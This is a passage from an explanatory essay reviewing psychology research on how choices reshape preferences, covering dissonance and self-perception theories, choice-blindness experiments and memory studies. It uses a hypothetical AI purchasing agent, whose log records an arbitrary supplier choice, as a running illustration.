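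Another of these experiments is a bigger problem for Bem. After people had made their choices, Nakamura and Kawabata told them that the selection had really been random, but people still rated the chosen faces higher. An observer who knows that a choice was random can't infer a preference from it. In the working paper *Spreading of Alternatives Without a Perception of Choice*, Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2024) report three studies in which ratings spread apart even though people had not chosen and did not believe they had. Munz and colleagues suggest that people can rationalize an outcome in much the same way whether or not they chose it. If this is right, inferring a preference from one's own act can't be the only cause of spread.

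Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment is also evidence against Bem's account, because an observer's inference would not depend on whether the speaker expected the pill to make them tense. But his account may still hold where people have no strong feelings to begin with. A purchasing agent that judges two suppliers equal likewise has no strong preference to begin with.

### Thinking harder about a close choice

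In both explanations, preferences change after the choice. Lee and Daunizeau suggest that much of the change happens before it. People start with rough estimates of how much they like things. When two estimates are close or uncertain, they don't feel confident enough to choose, so they think about details they had ignored and revise the estimates until one option stands out. On this view, people "may simply be choosing what they have come to like". If the revised estimates last, the second ratings will favour the chosen item more than the first ones did.

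The revision account and dissonance theory both predict the most spread for near ties, but Lee and Daunizeau argue that they differ on the effects of certainty about the options' values and confidence in the choice. If someone is certain that two snacks are equally good, dissonance theory predicts a large spread because choosing between them should cause the most conflict. The revision account predicts a small spread because she has little left to learn about the snacks. Dissonance theory also predicts more spread when she is unsure of her choice, since she has more discomfort to remove, whereas the revision account predicts more when she is confident, since confidence is a sign that her thinking separated the options.

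Lee and Daunizeau tested these predictions on 123 people, who rated 108 sweet snacks, chose between pairs of them, and reported how sure they were of each rating and choice. Of the participants, 65 made their choices after the first round of rating and before the second, while the other 58, the control group, rated the snacks twice before choosing. The spread was 5.0 points in the first group and 2.6 in the control group, so about half of the first group's spread depended on choosing before the second rating.

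| | Dissonance account | Revision account | People who chose between ratings | Compared with the control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surer of the first ratings | More spread | Less spread | Less spread | No significant difference |
| Surer of the choice | Less spread | More spread | More spread | Link slightly stronger, just significant |

The results fit the revision account, but the control group weakens that support. The artefact that Chen and Risen identified also makes confidence and spread correlate, because a person whose first ratings understate how much more she likes one snack tends to choose it confidently. By Lee and Daunizeau's figures, the correlation was about three quarters as strong in the control group as among those who chose first.

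They also worked out the dissonance predictions themselves and say that nobody had stated them before, so a defender of Festinger could reject those predictions. For example, people reported their confidence just after choosing, and may already have justified the choice to themselves by then. This objection does not apply to certainty about the first ratings, which people reported before choosing, but that was the result that did not differ significantly from the control group.

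Slower choices produced slightly less spread, although one might expect people who deliberate longer to revise more. Lee and Daunizeau show that some models of decision-making predict the smaller spread, since people may hesitate longest when thinking fails to separate the options. Other models do not predict it, and Lee and Daunizeau treat the finding as inconclusive.

Selinger and Tapp found that more careful thinking adds only a tiny bias to the rate-rate-choose comparison, but their model assumes that a person's errors in one ranking are unrelated to her errors in another. The bias can be much larger if she repeats the same error.

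Suppose a woman would rate two snacks 7 every time because she hasn't thought carefully about either. When asked to choose, she thinks about them and finds that each is worth 6 or 8 to her, with equal probability. She takes the better one. As in the earlier example, the chosen snack is worth 7.5 on average and the rejected one 6.5, so her second ratings show a spread of 1. A woman in the control group gives her second ratings before choosing, so she rates both snacks 7 again and shows a spread of 0. A researcher using the rate-rate-choose control would therefore attribute the whole one-point spread to the choice.

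That is correct in one sense, because she would not have thought about the snacks if nobody had asked her to choose. But it fails the test proposed for the two suppliers, because reversing the order of the snacks would not have changed which one she ended up preferring. If all choice-induced change were of this kind, an accidental choice could never create a preference.

Blind-choice experiments, such as Sharot's with holiday destinations, suggest that some of the change does not come from comparing the options, since participants cannot see them when they choose. Lee and Daunizeau accept that a process after the choice may contribute, but think that earlier work has overestimated its effect. They cite a spread of 0.07 in Sharot's blind experiment, compared with 0.38 after ordinary choices and 0.11 in a control condition in other work by the same group. Subtracting the control leaves 0.27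 for ordinary choices, so blind choices produced about a quarter as much change. This comparison between separate experiments is rough, but it suggests that arbitrary choices have a real, though small, effect.

Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, tried to measure preference change as it happened. They asked 178 people to rate 100 snack foods on a 100-point scale, choose between 50 pairs and rate the foods again. Two of the three groups also used sliders to rate both foods in a pair at the moment of choice. In one of these groups, people then clicked on the food they preferred, and the gap between their ratings of the chosen and rejected foods had already widened by 4.0 points. In the other, the food with the higher slider rating counted as the choice, and the gap had widened by 6.5 points. In the final ratings, the gap was only about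 2 points wider than at the start in all three groups.

The 6.5-point figure is probably too high. People in that group could choose only by putting one slider above the other, so even an accidental difference counted as a preference. Lee and Holyoak also concede that people may have decided silently and then moved the sliders to match. The 2 points that remained at the end are more trustworthy because every participant saw the same pairs, taken from an earlier study. Selinger and Tapp's proof implies that pairs fixed in advance produce no average spread if preferences don't change.

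Brain studies have not settled the timing either. Cho reviews three in which brain activity during the choice predicted how far ratings would shift. This counts against Bem's account, which places the change at the second rating, but the activity might only reflect how torn people felt. In two other studies, researchers disrupted parts of the frontal cortex after the choice, just before the second rating, and the shift shrank or disappeared. Lee and Daunizeau reply that the disruption may have disturbed values that people had already revised. Cho concludes that preferences can change both during and after a choice.

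### Reasons that shift to fit the decision

Coherence theories, which Dan Simon, Keith Holyoak and others developed, treat a decision as a feedback loop. Suppose a woman is comparing a job with a short commute to one with a high salary, and some small thing puts the first job slightly ahead. She begins to feel that commuting matters more and salary less. That widens the first job's lead, which shifts her priorities further. By the time she decides, the first job seems clearly better and all her reasons favor it.

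In this account, people adjust what they care about until it fits the leading option, rather than discovering what they like, as in the revision account. The adjustment should therefore carry over to other decisions. For example, putting more weight on price would lead the purchasing agent to favor the cheap, slow supplier C.

Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak studied job choices of this sort in 2004. Varadarajan, Mahwish and colleagues repeated the design with 502 people in *Capturing Human Cognitive Styles with Language* (2025). Participants rated good and bad versions of four qualities (commute, vacation, office and salary) from −5 to 5 and gave each quality a weight from 1 to 8. A quality's score was the difference between its two ratings, multiplied by its weight. For example, someone who rated an 18-minute commute +3 and a 40-minute commute −1, with a weight of 5, would have a commute score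 of 20.

Company A offered the good commute and vacation, and company B the good office and salary. A company's score was the sum of its two strong qualities minus the sum of its two weak ones, so it could range from −320 to 320. The experimenters added a random detail about location, either a fun mall or a dull construction site nearby, and 83 per cent of people chose the company it favoured. When participants repeated the ratings afterwards, their chosen company's score had risen by 25.6 on average.

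The score combines weights with ratings of desirability, so the figure does not show that the weights changed. Varadarajan and colleagues also do not describe a rate-rate-choose control, so part of the rise may only reflect what people already cared about. Grouping people by the random location rather than by the job they chose would avoid this problem.

Such shifts may not last. Lee and Holyoak cite studies in which people gave more importance to the qualities that favoured their choice, but later moved back towards their earlier ratings, in one case within 15 minutes when they had other tasks to do. Most of the shift may therefore be gone by the time people face a similar decision.

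Hornsby and Love (2020), in *How decisions and the desire for coherency shape subjective preferences over time*, turned the idea of coherence into a computer model. The model describes each option by its qualities, and its preferences consist of an ideal value for each quality and a weight for how much attention the quality gets. With two qualities, the distance between an option and the ideal is:

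distance = √(weight₁ × (option₁ − ideal₁)² + weight₂ × (option₂ − ideal₂)²)

The model is more likely to choose options closer to its ideal values. After each choice, it slightly adjusts those values and its weights to make the same choice more likely in future. It receives no reward or other feedback on whether the choice was good.

In one simulation, two types of option had the same value for the first quality but different values for the second, like beers that taste alike but have different labels. Type a was centred on (0.2, 0.8) and type b on (0.2, 0.2). The model's ideal started at (0.5, 0.5), equally far from both, with equal weights on the two qualities. Under Hornsby and Love's update rule, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a scaling factor of 1, choosing one typical type a option moves the second ideal value from 0.5 to 0.505. The first stays at 0.5, because the two types do not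 differ on that quality. Type a is now slightly closer to the ideal, so the model is slightly more likely to choose it again. Over 10,000 choices, the model came to prefer type a and put more weight on the second quality. Hornsby and Love attribute this to accidents in its early choices.

They also found a similar effect in people. Participants chose between two political candidates on trivial grounds, such as whether the candidate liked cats or dogs. The chosen candidate then revealed a political belief, and participants became more likely to agree with it, whether it was left-wing or right-wing. They did not know the candidate's position when they chose, so their own views on the issue could hardly have guided the choice. But they may have agreed out of loyalty to the candidate they had just chosen, which would not require any change in how they weighed political issues.

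### Infants and perceptual judgments

Elliot Aronson and Claude Steele revised dissonance theory around a person's self-image. Aronson held that people feel discomfort when they act against their self-concept, and Steele held that they feel it when an act threatens their moral beliefs and values. Both accounts require a fairly developed self-image, which infants presumably lack.

Silver, Stahl and colleagues (2020), in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking*, ran seven experiments with 189 infants who could not yet talk. In the basic procedure, as Cho describes it, infants aged 10 to 20 months chose one of two toys they liked about equally, and then chose between the rejected toy and a new one. They tended to avoid the rejected toy, but not if someone else had made the first choice for them. Silver and colleagues conclude that choices shape preferences even without much experience of making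 decisions or a well-developed sense of self. If they are right, no account that requires a verbal self-image can explain the whole effect, though Cho adds that a self-image may still play a part in adults.

The infant experiments face the same objection as the sticker experiment with four-year-olds, that the first choice may only have revealed an existing preference. Silver and colleagues say that existing attitudes to the toys do not explain their results. A blind choice would be a stronger safeguard, but Cho reports that the effect did not appear when the infants chose blind. She suggests that infants may lack the cognitive ability or experience needed for a blind choice to produce the effect. Some of the original effect may also have come from preferences the infants already had.

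Bem's account is consistent with these results if the inference does not require words. Infants might treat their own reaching for a toy as a sign that they want it, though the experiments do not show whether they do.

Choices can also shift judgments that have nothing to do with liking. In 2023 Kim and Cho asked people to rate how heavily blended composite photographs of faces looked, then to choose the more blended photograph from pairs with similar ratings. In 2024 they did the same with clusters of dots, asking about roundness. In both studies, ratings rose for the chosen items and fell for the rejected ones. Choosing the rounder of two clusters is unlikely to cause much regret, so discomfort is an unconvincing explanation. People may have looked more closely at the dots to choose, or adjusted their second rating to match their choice.

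### Explanations that work without feelings

Festinger's explanation can't apply to a system with no feelings. Its stored statements might contradict each other, but no discomfort would push it to resolve the contradiction. Versions that depend on guilt or a threatened self-image can't apply either. The action-based version is less clear-cut, because a program can have conflicting plans. A designer could make the program raise the value of whichever plan it starts, so that it doesn't keep switching. But this rule for sticking to a plan would work without any discomfort.

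Bem's explanation can apply to a system without feelings if the system has a record of its own acts, is uncertain about what it prefers, and tends to treat its acts as evidence of its preferences. The purchasing agent meets these conditions if it reads "chose A for its price" in its log and concludes that it cares about price. If the log also recorded that A was first in the list, the agent would have less reason to draw this conclusion, just as an observer learns less about someone's opinion from praise they were paid $20 to give.

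The revision account could apply to any system that starts with rough estimates, uses more computation on close choices and keeps the improved estimates. This process would make the purchasing agent better informed, but it would not make the agent prefer an option because of where it happened to appear in a list.

Staying consistent with an accidental choice can turn it into a preference, even without feelings. This happens in Hornsby and Love's model because they gave it a rule that makes each past choice more likely to recur. A language-model agent has no such rule in ordinary use, so any tendency to favour its earlier choices would have to come from its input or from retraining.

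## Choice blindness: giving reasons for choices one did not make

A log can be wrong about what an agent chose as well as why. Suppose the purchasing agent ordered from A, but a software fault recorded the order under B. A month later the agent has only the log to go on, so it would probably accept that it chose B. People can make a similar mistake within seconds of choosing. Since 2005, psychologists at Lund University in Sweden have run experiments in which they secretly swap the thing a person chose for the thing she rejected. Most people do not notice the swap, and they go on to explain why they chose the thing they had rejected. The Lund group calls this choice blindness.

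### The face experiment

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) borrowed a trick from card magic. An experimenter held up photographs of two women and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. He then laid both pictures face down, slid one across the table, and asked the participant to pick it up and explain the choice. Usually it was the picture the participant had chosen, but on some trials each picture had a second card hidden behind it that showed the other woman. On those trials the experimenter slid across the card hidden behind the chosen picture, covering the original with his sleeve. The exchange took about two seconds.

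Each of the 120 participants judged 15 pairs, and the experimenter switched the 7th, 10th and 14th. For comparison, participants also explained three choices that he had not switched. Participants had either two seconds, five seconds or as long as they liked to look at each pair. Some saw pairs of faces that independent raters had judged fairly similar, and others saw pairs that looked quite different.

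After dropping two people who saw how the trick worked, Johansson and colleagues had 354 switches to analyse. Participants noticed 46 of them (13 per cent) at once. Afterwards, an interviewer asked increasingly pointed questions about whether anything had seemed odd, then revealed the trick and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the switched pictures. Even counting correct picks from people who also pointed to unswitched pictures, participants noticed at most 26 per cent of the switches. They noticed slightly more when they had unlimited time, but it made no difference whether the two faces looked alike.

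Before revealing the trick, the interviewer described it as a hypothetical experiment. Of the people who had not noticed the switch, 84 per cent believed they would have noticed it in such an experiment.

Raters who did not know which explanations followed a switch compared the two sets and found no significant difference in how emotional, detailed or confident they were. People were no more likely to laugh after a switch, or to say they had no idea why they had made their choice. The only difference was that people questioned their own motives more often after a switch, but they did so in only 5 per cent of those explanations.

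Some explanations fitted only the face the participant had not chosen. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said, "I chose her because she had dark hair." Other explanations fitted only the original choice. For example, one participant said she had liked the smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Still other explanations were too general to fit one face better than the other.

Earlier work had shown that people misreport their reasons, but only at the level of groups. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that shoppers comparing identical pairs of stockings tended to choose the one on the right and then explained their choice by its quality. This is close to the purchasing agent's mistake of picking by list order and giving price as the reason. The researchers could not tell which shoppers had been swayed by position. Switching the cards reveals the error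 in individuals, because a person who chose a blonde and then praises the dark hair on the switched card cannot be reporting why she made her choice.

Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people also make up their explanations on ordinary trials, since these look so much like the ones they give when the pictures have been switched. The comparison cannot settle this, because on an ordinary trial the picture in a person's hand is the one she chose. If she just describes that picture, her explanation will sound right whether or not it gives the real cause of her choice.

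### From jam to politics

Faces may be a special case, because people take them in as a whole and struggle to put the differences into words. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010) therefore tested taste and smell in *Magic at the marketplace*. At a stand in a Lund supermarket, they asked 180 shoppers to compare two jams and two teas. For one of these comparisons, the experimenters used jars with a lid at each end and a divider in the middle, so that turning a jar over swapped its contents. Shoppers tasted or smelled both samples and chose one. The experimenters then turned the jars over, so when shoppers tried their choice again and explained why they preferred it, they were sampling the one they had rejected.

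Shoppers noticed about a third of the switches, counting those who said only that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. They missed more than half of the switches between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. The experimenters had promised some shoppers the jam or tea they chose as a gift, expecting this to make them more careful. The promise made no difference for jam, but for tea, shoppers expecting a gift noticed only 20 per cent of the switches, while the others noticed 46 per cent.

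In 2012 Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg extended this work to moral opinions. People rated their agreement with a series of statements, some about general moral principles and others about issues in the news. Before going over the answers with them, the researchers reversed the meaning of two statements and left the ratings unchanged. The experimenter read each new position back and asked for their reasons. Of the participants, 69 per cent accepted at least one reversal. Even when people had given the most extreme rating possible, they missed almost a third of the reversals. Those who objected usually thought they had misread the statement the first time.

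The group also used the method on the streets of Malmö and Lund shortly before Sweden's 2010 general election. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2011) describe the early results in *Preference Change through Choice*. People said how they intended to vote, then gave their opinions on twelve campaign issues. While appearing to take notes, the experimenter filled in a second set of answers that favoured the other side and stuck it over the first. People justified some of these answers, added up a score with the experimenter, and stated their voting intention again.

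Participants noticed only about 20 per cent of the altered answers, and 91 per cent of participants accepted a total that put them in the opposing camp. Ten per cent then moved their vote from one coalition to the other, 22 per cent went from supporting a coalition to being undecided, and 3 per cent went from undecided to a clear intention, so 35 per cent changed their stated vote. Johansson and colleagues conclude that more than half of the participants were open to persuasion, but that figure includes people who only became less sure and about 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after. Some of those who changed their vote may have been reasoning well from bad information, since learning that your opinions match the other side's programme is a fair reason to reconsider.

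| What the experimenters switched | Noticed at once | Noticed in all |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 13% | at most 26% |
| Jam | 14% | 33% |
| Tea | 14% | 32% |
| General moral principles | about a third | about two fifths |
| Moral issues in the news | nearly half | about half |
| Answers to an election survey | not reported separately | 20% |

The chapter also covers gambles, such as a 45 per cent chance of losing £100 against a certain loss of £50. People made a series of these choices and later confirmed or rejected them, but the experimenters had changed some to go against the person's usual attitude to risk. Few people noticed the changes, and they were as satisfied with the altered choices as with their own. When they faced the same gambles a third time, their answers had shifted towards the altered ones. This could mean that they had become more or less cautious in general, or only that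 they were repeating what they thought they had said. Offering them new gambles would show which, just as supplier C showed whether the purchasing agent had come to like A or to care more about price. In 2026, researchers tried switching the choices of human annotators and language models, as a later section describes.

### Whether the false choice becomes a real preference

People may accept the wrong face without coming to like it, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, tested whether people's preferences changed. Forty participants chose between the faces in 15 pairs and explained six of their choices. In three of those six, the experimenter had switched the faces. After each explanation, participants rated both faces from 1 to 10. They then chose again from all 15 pairs, with no switches, and finally rated every face on its own in random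 order. They noticed a third of the switches overall.

| | Ordinary pairs | Switched pairs | Switch noticed | Switch not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the same face the second time | 93.3% | 56.6% | 82.5% | 43.8% |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, first rating | +1.49 | −0.35 | −0.04 | −0.5 |
| Lead of the originally chosen face, final rating | +1.2 | +0.2 | +0.5 | +0.09 |

When people had not noticed the switch, they later picked the face they had first rejected more than half the time. The final ratings changed mostly because that face was rated higher, averaging 5.2 when the experimenter had falsely presented it as the person's choice and 4.6 when he had not. The rating of the face they had actually chosen hardly changed.

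Switching choices at random avoids Chen and Risen's objection to the free-choice experiment, because chance, rather than a person's own taste, determines which face she believes she chose. Suppose 100 people look at the same pair of faces and 60 prefer the left one. The experimenter switches the cards for a random half of those 60 and a random half of the other 40. Fifty people then hold the left face and 50 hold the right, and each group contains 30 people who prefer the left face and 20 who prefer the right. If the belief about the choice had no effect, 60 per cent of each group would pick the left face next time.

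When Johansson and colleagues regrouped their data in this way, people who had held the left face rated it 0.9 points above the right one in the final ratings, whereas people who had held the right face rated the left one 0.1 points below it (Cohen's d = 0.73). They contrast this with the 0.26 that Izuma and Murayama found for corrected free-choice experiments. But the 0.73 comes from comparing people who were pushed in opposite directions, and the 0.26 from comparing people who were pushed with people who were not. If both pushes are equally strong, half of 0.73, or about 0.37, is the fairer figure to compare with 0.26. That is close to the 0.40 in the larger meta-analysis by Enisman and colleagues, although the experiments differ too much for the match to mean much.

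The result is protected against Chen and Risen's objection only if the analysis includes everyone. People with strong preferences are probably more likely to notice a switch, so the last column of the table may overrepresent people who barely preferred either face. Johansson and colleagues based their main result on all the switches for this reason. The drop from 93.3 to 56.6 per cent is therefore better evidence than the more striking figure of 43.8 per cent.

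People who hold the wrong face also look at it for longer, and familiarity can make a picture more attractive. To check this, Johansson and colleagues ran another experiment with 40 people. Half went through the switches without giving ratings. The experimenter openly handed the other half either the face they had chosen or the one they had rejected, to look at for ten seconds. The first group repeated their choice for 83 per cent of ordinary pairs and 62 per cent of switched ones. The second group repeated theirs 88 per cent of the time after looking at the chosen face and 78 per cent after looking at the rejected one, a difference that could be due to chance.

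Familiarity alone does not seem to explain the effect, since 62 per cent is significantly below 78. But the difference is only just significant, and the test treated the 120 choices as independent when 40 people had made three each. Longer viewing may account for some of the change.

All of this happened within one session, but in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) brought people back a week later. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University marked on a tablet how far they agreed with twelve political statements, such as a proposal to put the state back in charge of schools. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The software had moved two of these across the middle of the scale, so that a person who had agreed now appeared to disagree. Participants could correct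 any answer by pressing a button, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

Strandberg and colleagues randomly assigned people to two groups. One group only read out each statement and confirmed their position on it. The other group also had to explain why they held that view, while the experimenter avoided discussing it with them. Everyone rated the statements again a few minutes later and about a week later.

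Attitudes moved towards the false answers in both groups, and the shift was still present a week later. It was considerably larger among people who had given reasons. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. Answers that the software had left alone stayed stable, so general drift in people's views does not explain the shift.

Because participants were randomly assigned to give reasons or not, the larger shift among those who did is good evidence that explaining a false answer strengthens its effect. But the content of the reasons may not have mattered, since people who explained also spent longer thinking about the statement. Comparisons limited to answers that people accepted have a second problem. If having to explain an answer helped people with firm views notice the switch, the accepted answers in that group would come from people whose views were easier to change.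 The next section covers other relevant evidence on stating reasons.

Results on how long such changes last are mixed. Strandberg and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment with faces by Taya and others, in which false feedback shifted preferences at first but had no effect a week later. But a follow-up to Sharot's blind-choice experiment with holiday destinations found that some of the changes lasted up to three years. Strangers' faces are easy to forget, whereas people encounter political questions repeatedly and can readily give reasons for their views, but none of these studies compared the two directly.

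### Politeness, weak preferences and hidden awareness

Several findings count against the possibility that participants notice the switch but keep quiet to avoid embarrassing the experimenter, then guess what the study is about and adjust their later answers to suit. In the supermarket study, Hall and colleagues told shoppers about the switch before asking one last time whether they had noticed it, which if anything should have encouraged them to claim falsely that they had. Shoppers who missed the switch were as confident in their choice as shoppers whose samples were not switched, and found the samples just as easy to tell apart. Many participants in the face experiments were openly astonished when they learned of the switch.

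The tea result is harder to dismiss. Shoppers expecting a gift reported fewer switches, as they would if gratitude had made them less willing to complain. Hall and colleagues favor the explanation that the other shoppers over-reported, since people who will take the tea home have a motive to be honest about it. They concede that either explanation fits.

In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) arranged for people to reach the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action. People made the reverse of the usual mistake and rejected the outcome, with very high confidence, and their later preferences changed as a result. Politeness is a weaker explanation here, because a participant who was trying to please would be unlikely to refuse the face she wanted. The finding also suggests that people judge whether an outcome is theirs partly by the movement they made,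 as well as by comparing it with what they had in mind.

People might also sense that something is wrong but be unable to say so, or not trust the feeling enough to mention it. Johansson and colleagues describe a computer version of the task, unpublished at the time, that recorded eye movements and pupil size. Pupils widen when a person is surprised or thinking hard, and they widened when people reported a switch. When people did not report it, their pupils were no wider than on ordinary trials, and they looked at the pictures as they did on those trials. These measurements give no sign of hidden awareness, although a method that detects open surprise might miss faint unease.

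Johansson and colleagues take the pupil data as a reason to prefer Bem's self-perception account to Festinger's theory of discomfort, but Festinger's theory would predict the same result. A person who believes she chose the face in her hand should feel no more than the ordinary discomfort of having given up the other one, so her pupils should look the same as on an ordinary trial.

The last alternative explanation is that people had little preference to begin with. Johansson and colleagues reply that participants repeated 93 per cent of their ordinary choices, which suggests stable preferences. But on those trials the experimenter had also handed people the chosen face and asked them to explain their choice. If holding and defending a face makes people like it more, the 93 per cent partly reflects the effect under study.

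Some evidence suggests that people notice switches more often when their preferences are stronger. In the jam experiment, people were more likely to notice a switch when they had rated the two jams further apart, though this was not true of tea. They also noticed more switches between the least similar pairs than between the most similar ones. Yet people with strong opinions can still miss a switch, as the extreme moral ratings show. In the 2012 survey, politically active people were better at spotting reversed statements about current issues. Strandberg and colleagues found no link with political involvement, but people who scored higher on analytical skill corrected more of the false answers.

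A later change in preference is just as real when the original preference was weak. But one should expect such changes only where preferences are weak, and the purchasing agent's choice between two equally good suppliers is clearly such a case.

### Wrong about the choice, or wrong about the preference

Suppose a shopper chooses cinnamon-apple jam, receives grapefruit, and says that she picked it for its bitterness. Philosophers have described her mistake in two ways. In the first, called choice error, she still prefers cinnamon-apple but is wrong about which jam she chose, and she credits herself with a taste for bitter jam that she does not have. In the second, called choice change, she has come to prefer grapefruit since the experimenter presented it as her choice. She reports her present taste correctly but doesn't know that it is new or what caused it.

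The difference matters for self-knowledge. Some philosophers hold that being able to defend an attitude with reasons is a sign that a person knows it from the inside and has made it her own. If choice error is right, people can defend attitudes they lack just as fluently as attitudes they have, so the sign is unreliable. If choice change is right, people do know their current attitudes, but those attitudes are unstable and people don't accurately remember how they came to hold them.

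Two arguments favour choice change. First, we normally take people at their word about what they like, and an earlier choice that went the other way is not enough to overrule them, because people often change their minds. Second, the new preference goes on to guide behaviour, as in the repeated choices between faces and the political ratings a week later, and a mere mistake about the past would not obviously do that. The philosopher Dominic Lopes argued in 2014 that the false belief about the choice produces the new preference. If so, error and change are compatible explanations, since the shopper has to be wrong about her choice before her taste can change to fit it.

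The face data suggest that the change, where it happens, is incomplete. At the end, people rated faces they had really chosen about 1.2 points above the other face. People who missed a switch should have favoured the false choice by the same margin if they had fully adopted the new preference, but they rated the two faces almost equally and went back to their original choice 44 per cent of the time. Some may have changed their minds while others made a passing mistake about what they had picked, and we cannot tell from an average how many did each.

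A more direct test would be to tell people about the switch and then measure their preferences again. If choice error explains the effect, the old preference should return once the mistake is corrected, whereas a preference that had really changed could survive the correction. Strandberg and colleagues took their last ratings before telling participants the truth, so their study can't distinguish between these explanations. Nakamura and Kawabata's experiment with invisible faces comes closer to this test, because they told people that their selections had been random and preference for the chosen faces still increased. However, those people had no earlier preference between the faces, so a correction might work better for the shopper who once preferred cinnamon-apple.

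## What remembering a choice and writing down reasons add

The log keeps the fact that the purchasing agent chose A and a reason for the choice, both of which the agent would otherwise lose when its task ends. Some experiments with people test whether a person has to remember a choice for it to change her preferences, and others test whether putting reasons into words changes her preferences further.

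### Whether people must remember the choice

Festinger's theory and Bem's both seem to require memory. Someone who has forgotten choosing the toaster cannot trace her discomfort to that choice, or infer from it that she likes the toaster. Lieberman, Ochsner and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Do Amnesics Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance Reduction?* with 12 patients who had anterograde amnesia, which leaves people with little or no ability to form new conscious memories. They compared the patients with 12 people of similar age and education.

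Everyone ranked two sets of 15 art prints, one by Monet and one by unknown Aboriginal artists. They named American cities for three minutes as a distraction, then made six choices between pairs of prints they might hang at home. The experimenters were interested in only one of these choices, which was between the prints a participant had ranked 4th and 10th in one set and those she had ranked 6th and 12th. Participants then named foreign cities, ranked all the prints again, and tried to say which ones they had chosen. In a second experiment, 32 Harvard students followed the same procedure, but half of them had to count low-pitched tones while choosing and re-ranking, which left them less attention for justifying their choices.

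| Group | Spread after a choice (places) | Spread at the same ranks with no choice | Knew whether they had chosen a print they recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with amnesia | 2.33 | −0.15 | 44% |
| Comparison group | 1.98 | +0.08 | 91% |
| Students counting tones | 1.35 | +0.06 | 67% |
| Students not counting | 1.32 | −0.16 | 73% |

The patients could only guess which prints they had chosen, yet their rankings spread apart as much as the other participants' did. Lieberman and colleagues concluded that preferences can change almost automatically. They suggested that what looks like rationalization to an onlooker may feel genuine to the people doing it, because they are unaware of the process. They also allowed that the patients might have changed their preferences while choosing, with the options still in view.

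The statistical objection to the free-choice experiment undermines this result. Izuma and Murayama point out that people in a rate-rate-choose control show spread even though they have not yet made a choice to remember. Spread without memory is therefore expected even if nobody's preferences changed. The prints with no choice correct only for regression to the mean, much as Brehm's calculation did. They cannot correct for what a choice reveals about existing tastes, because nobody chose between them. The match between the patients and the comparison group does not answer the objection either, because two groups whose rankings contain similar amounts of error will show similar amounts of false spread.

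Salti, El Karoui and colleagues (2014) returned to the question with a proper control in *Cognitive Dissonance Resolution Is Related to Episodic Memory*. They had noticed that Izuma's 2010 brain-imaging study, one of the four in the early pooled estimate of 0.26, mixed the effect of choosing with the effect of reading about the choice. While participants gave their second ratings, each item carried a written reminder of their earlier choice, such as "you rejected it". People in the rate-rate-choose condition saw no such reminder because they had not yet chosen.

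To separate them, Salti and colleagues repeated the procedure with 120 pictures of holiday destinations. During the second rating, 24 people saw the reminders and were told to ignore them, and another 24 saw no reminders. Each person chose between some pairs before the second rating and between other, similar pairs after it. Ratings within a pair spread further apart when the choice came before the second rating, by 0.64 points on an eight-point scale in the group with reminders and 0.25 in the group without. Both figures were significantly above zero, and so was the difference between them.

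Of these experiments, this one most resembles the agent's log. A few words about a past choice more than doubled the choice's apparent effect, even though people were told to ignore those words. Some of the increase may reflect a wish to look consistent, since a person who reads "you chose it" just before rating a place may rate it higher without liking it any more. But for a purchasing agent, a tendency to stay consistent with the log would be enough to decide the next order.

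Salti and colleagues also gave the group without reminders a surprise memory test at the end. They counted a pair as remembered only if the person correctly said which destination she had chosen and which she had rejected. Only the remembered pairs spread more than the control pairs.

Chammat, El Karoui and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive dissonance resolution depends on episodic memory*, found the same pattern in 20 more people while scanning their brains. During the second rating, the left hippocampus, a region involved in recalling past events, was more active for remembered pairs when people had already chosen between them. The researchers then studied six patients with epilepsy who had electrodes implanted near that region. In the four who showed the memory-linked preference change, electrical activity showed a matching difference 200 to 600 milliseconds after a picture appeared, before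 the patients gave their ratings, which took over a second on average. The other two showed neither the preference change nor the electrical difference. Six patients are very few, but the timing fits the idea that people recall a choice and then adjust their rating.

In the third part of their study, a direct reply to Lieberman's, Chammat and colleagues tested 12 patients with a milder memory disorder caused by neurodegenerative disease. As in the earlier study, the patients' ratings spread widely after a choice, but they spread more than in the control condition only for pairs the patients remembered. The researchers conclude that choosing changes preferences only when people remember the choice, and that the change happens when they next have to rate or choose. This view is closer to Bem's than to Festinger's.

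Their evidence for a link with memory is good, but their way of sorting the pairs makes it hard to tell cause from effect. They tested memory last, after any change in preference had happened. Suppose choosing changes some preferences and memory plays no part. A person who has forgotten her choice and has to guess will probably name whichever destination she likes more now. She will be right where her preference moved towards her choice and wrong where it moved away, so the pairs that moved towards her choice would end up in the "remembered" group even though she remembered nothing.

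Chammat and colleagues tried to guard against this problem by requiring correct answers about both destinations. But a person who goes by her current liking will get both right or both wrong. The patients gave correct answers for 26.8 per cent of pairs, and a person who guessed separately about each destination would score 25 per cent. If the patients either remembered a pair or guessed in that way, they truly remembered between 2 and 3 per cent of pairs, and about nine in ten of their correct answers were luck. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, counting a pair as remembered only if the patient also felt that she remembered it, and found the same pattern. This is a better test, though people may also feel surer that they chose something if they like it.

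The reminder experiment avoids this difficulty because the researchers supplied the information instead of sorting pairs by it afterwards. It shows that having a choice in view during the second rating can make the change larger. It is less certain whether a completely forgotten choice can still affect preferences. The patients' forgotten pairs showed no sign of this, but with 12 patients a small effect could easily go undetected.

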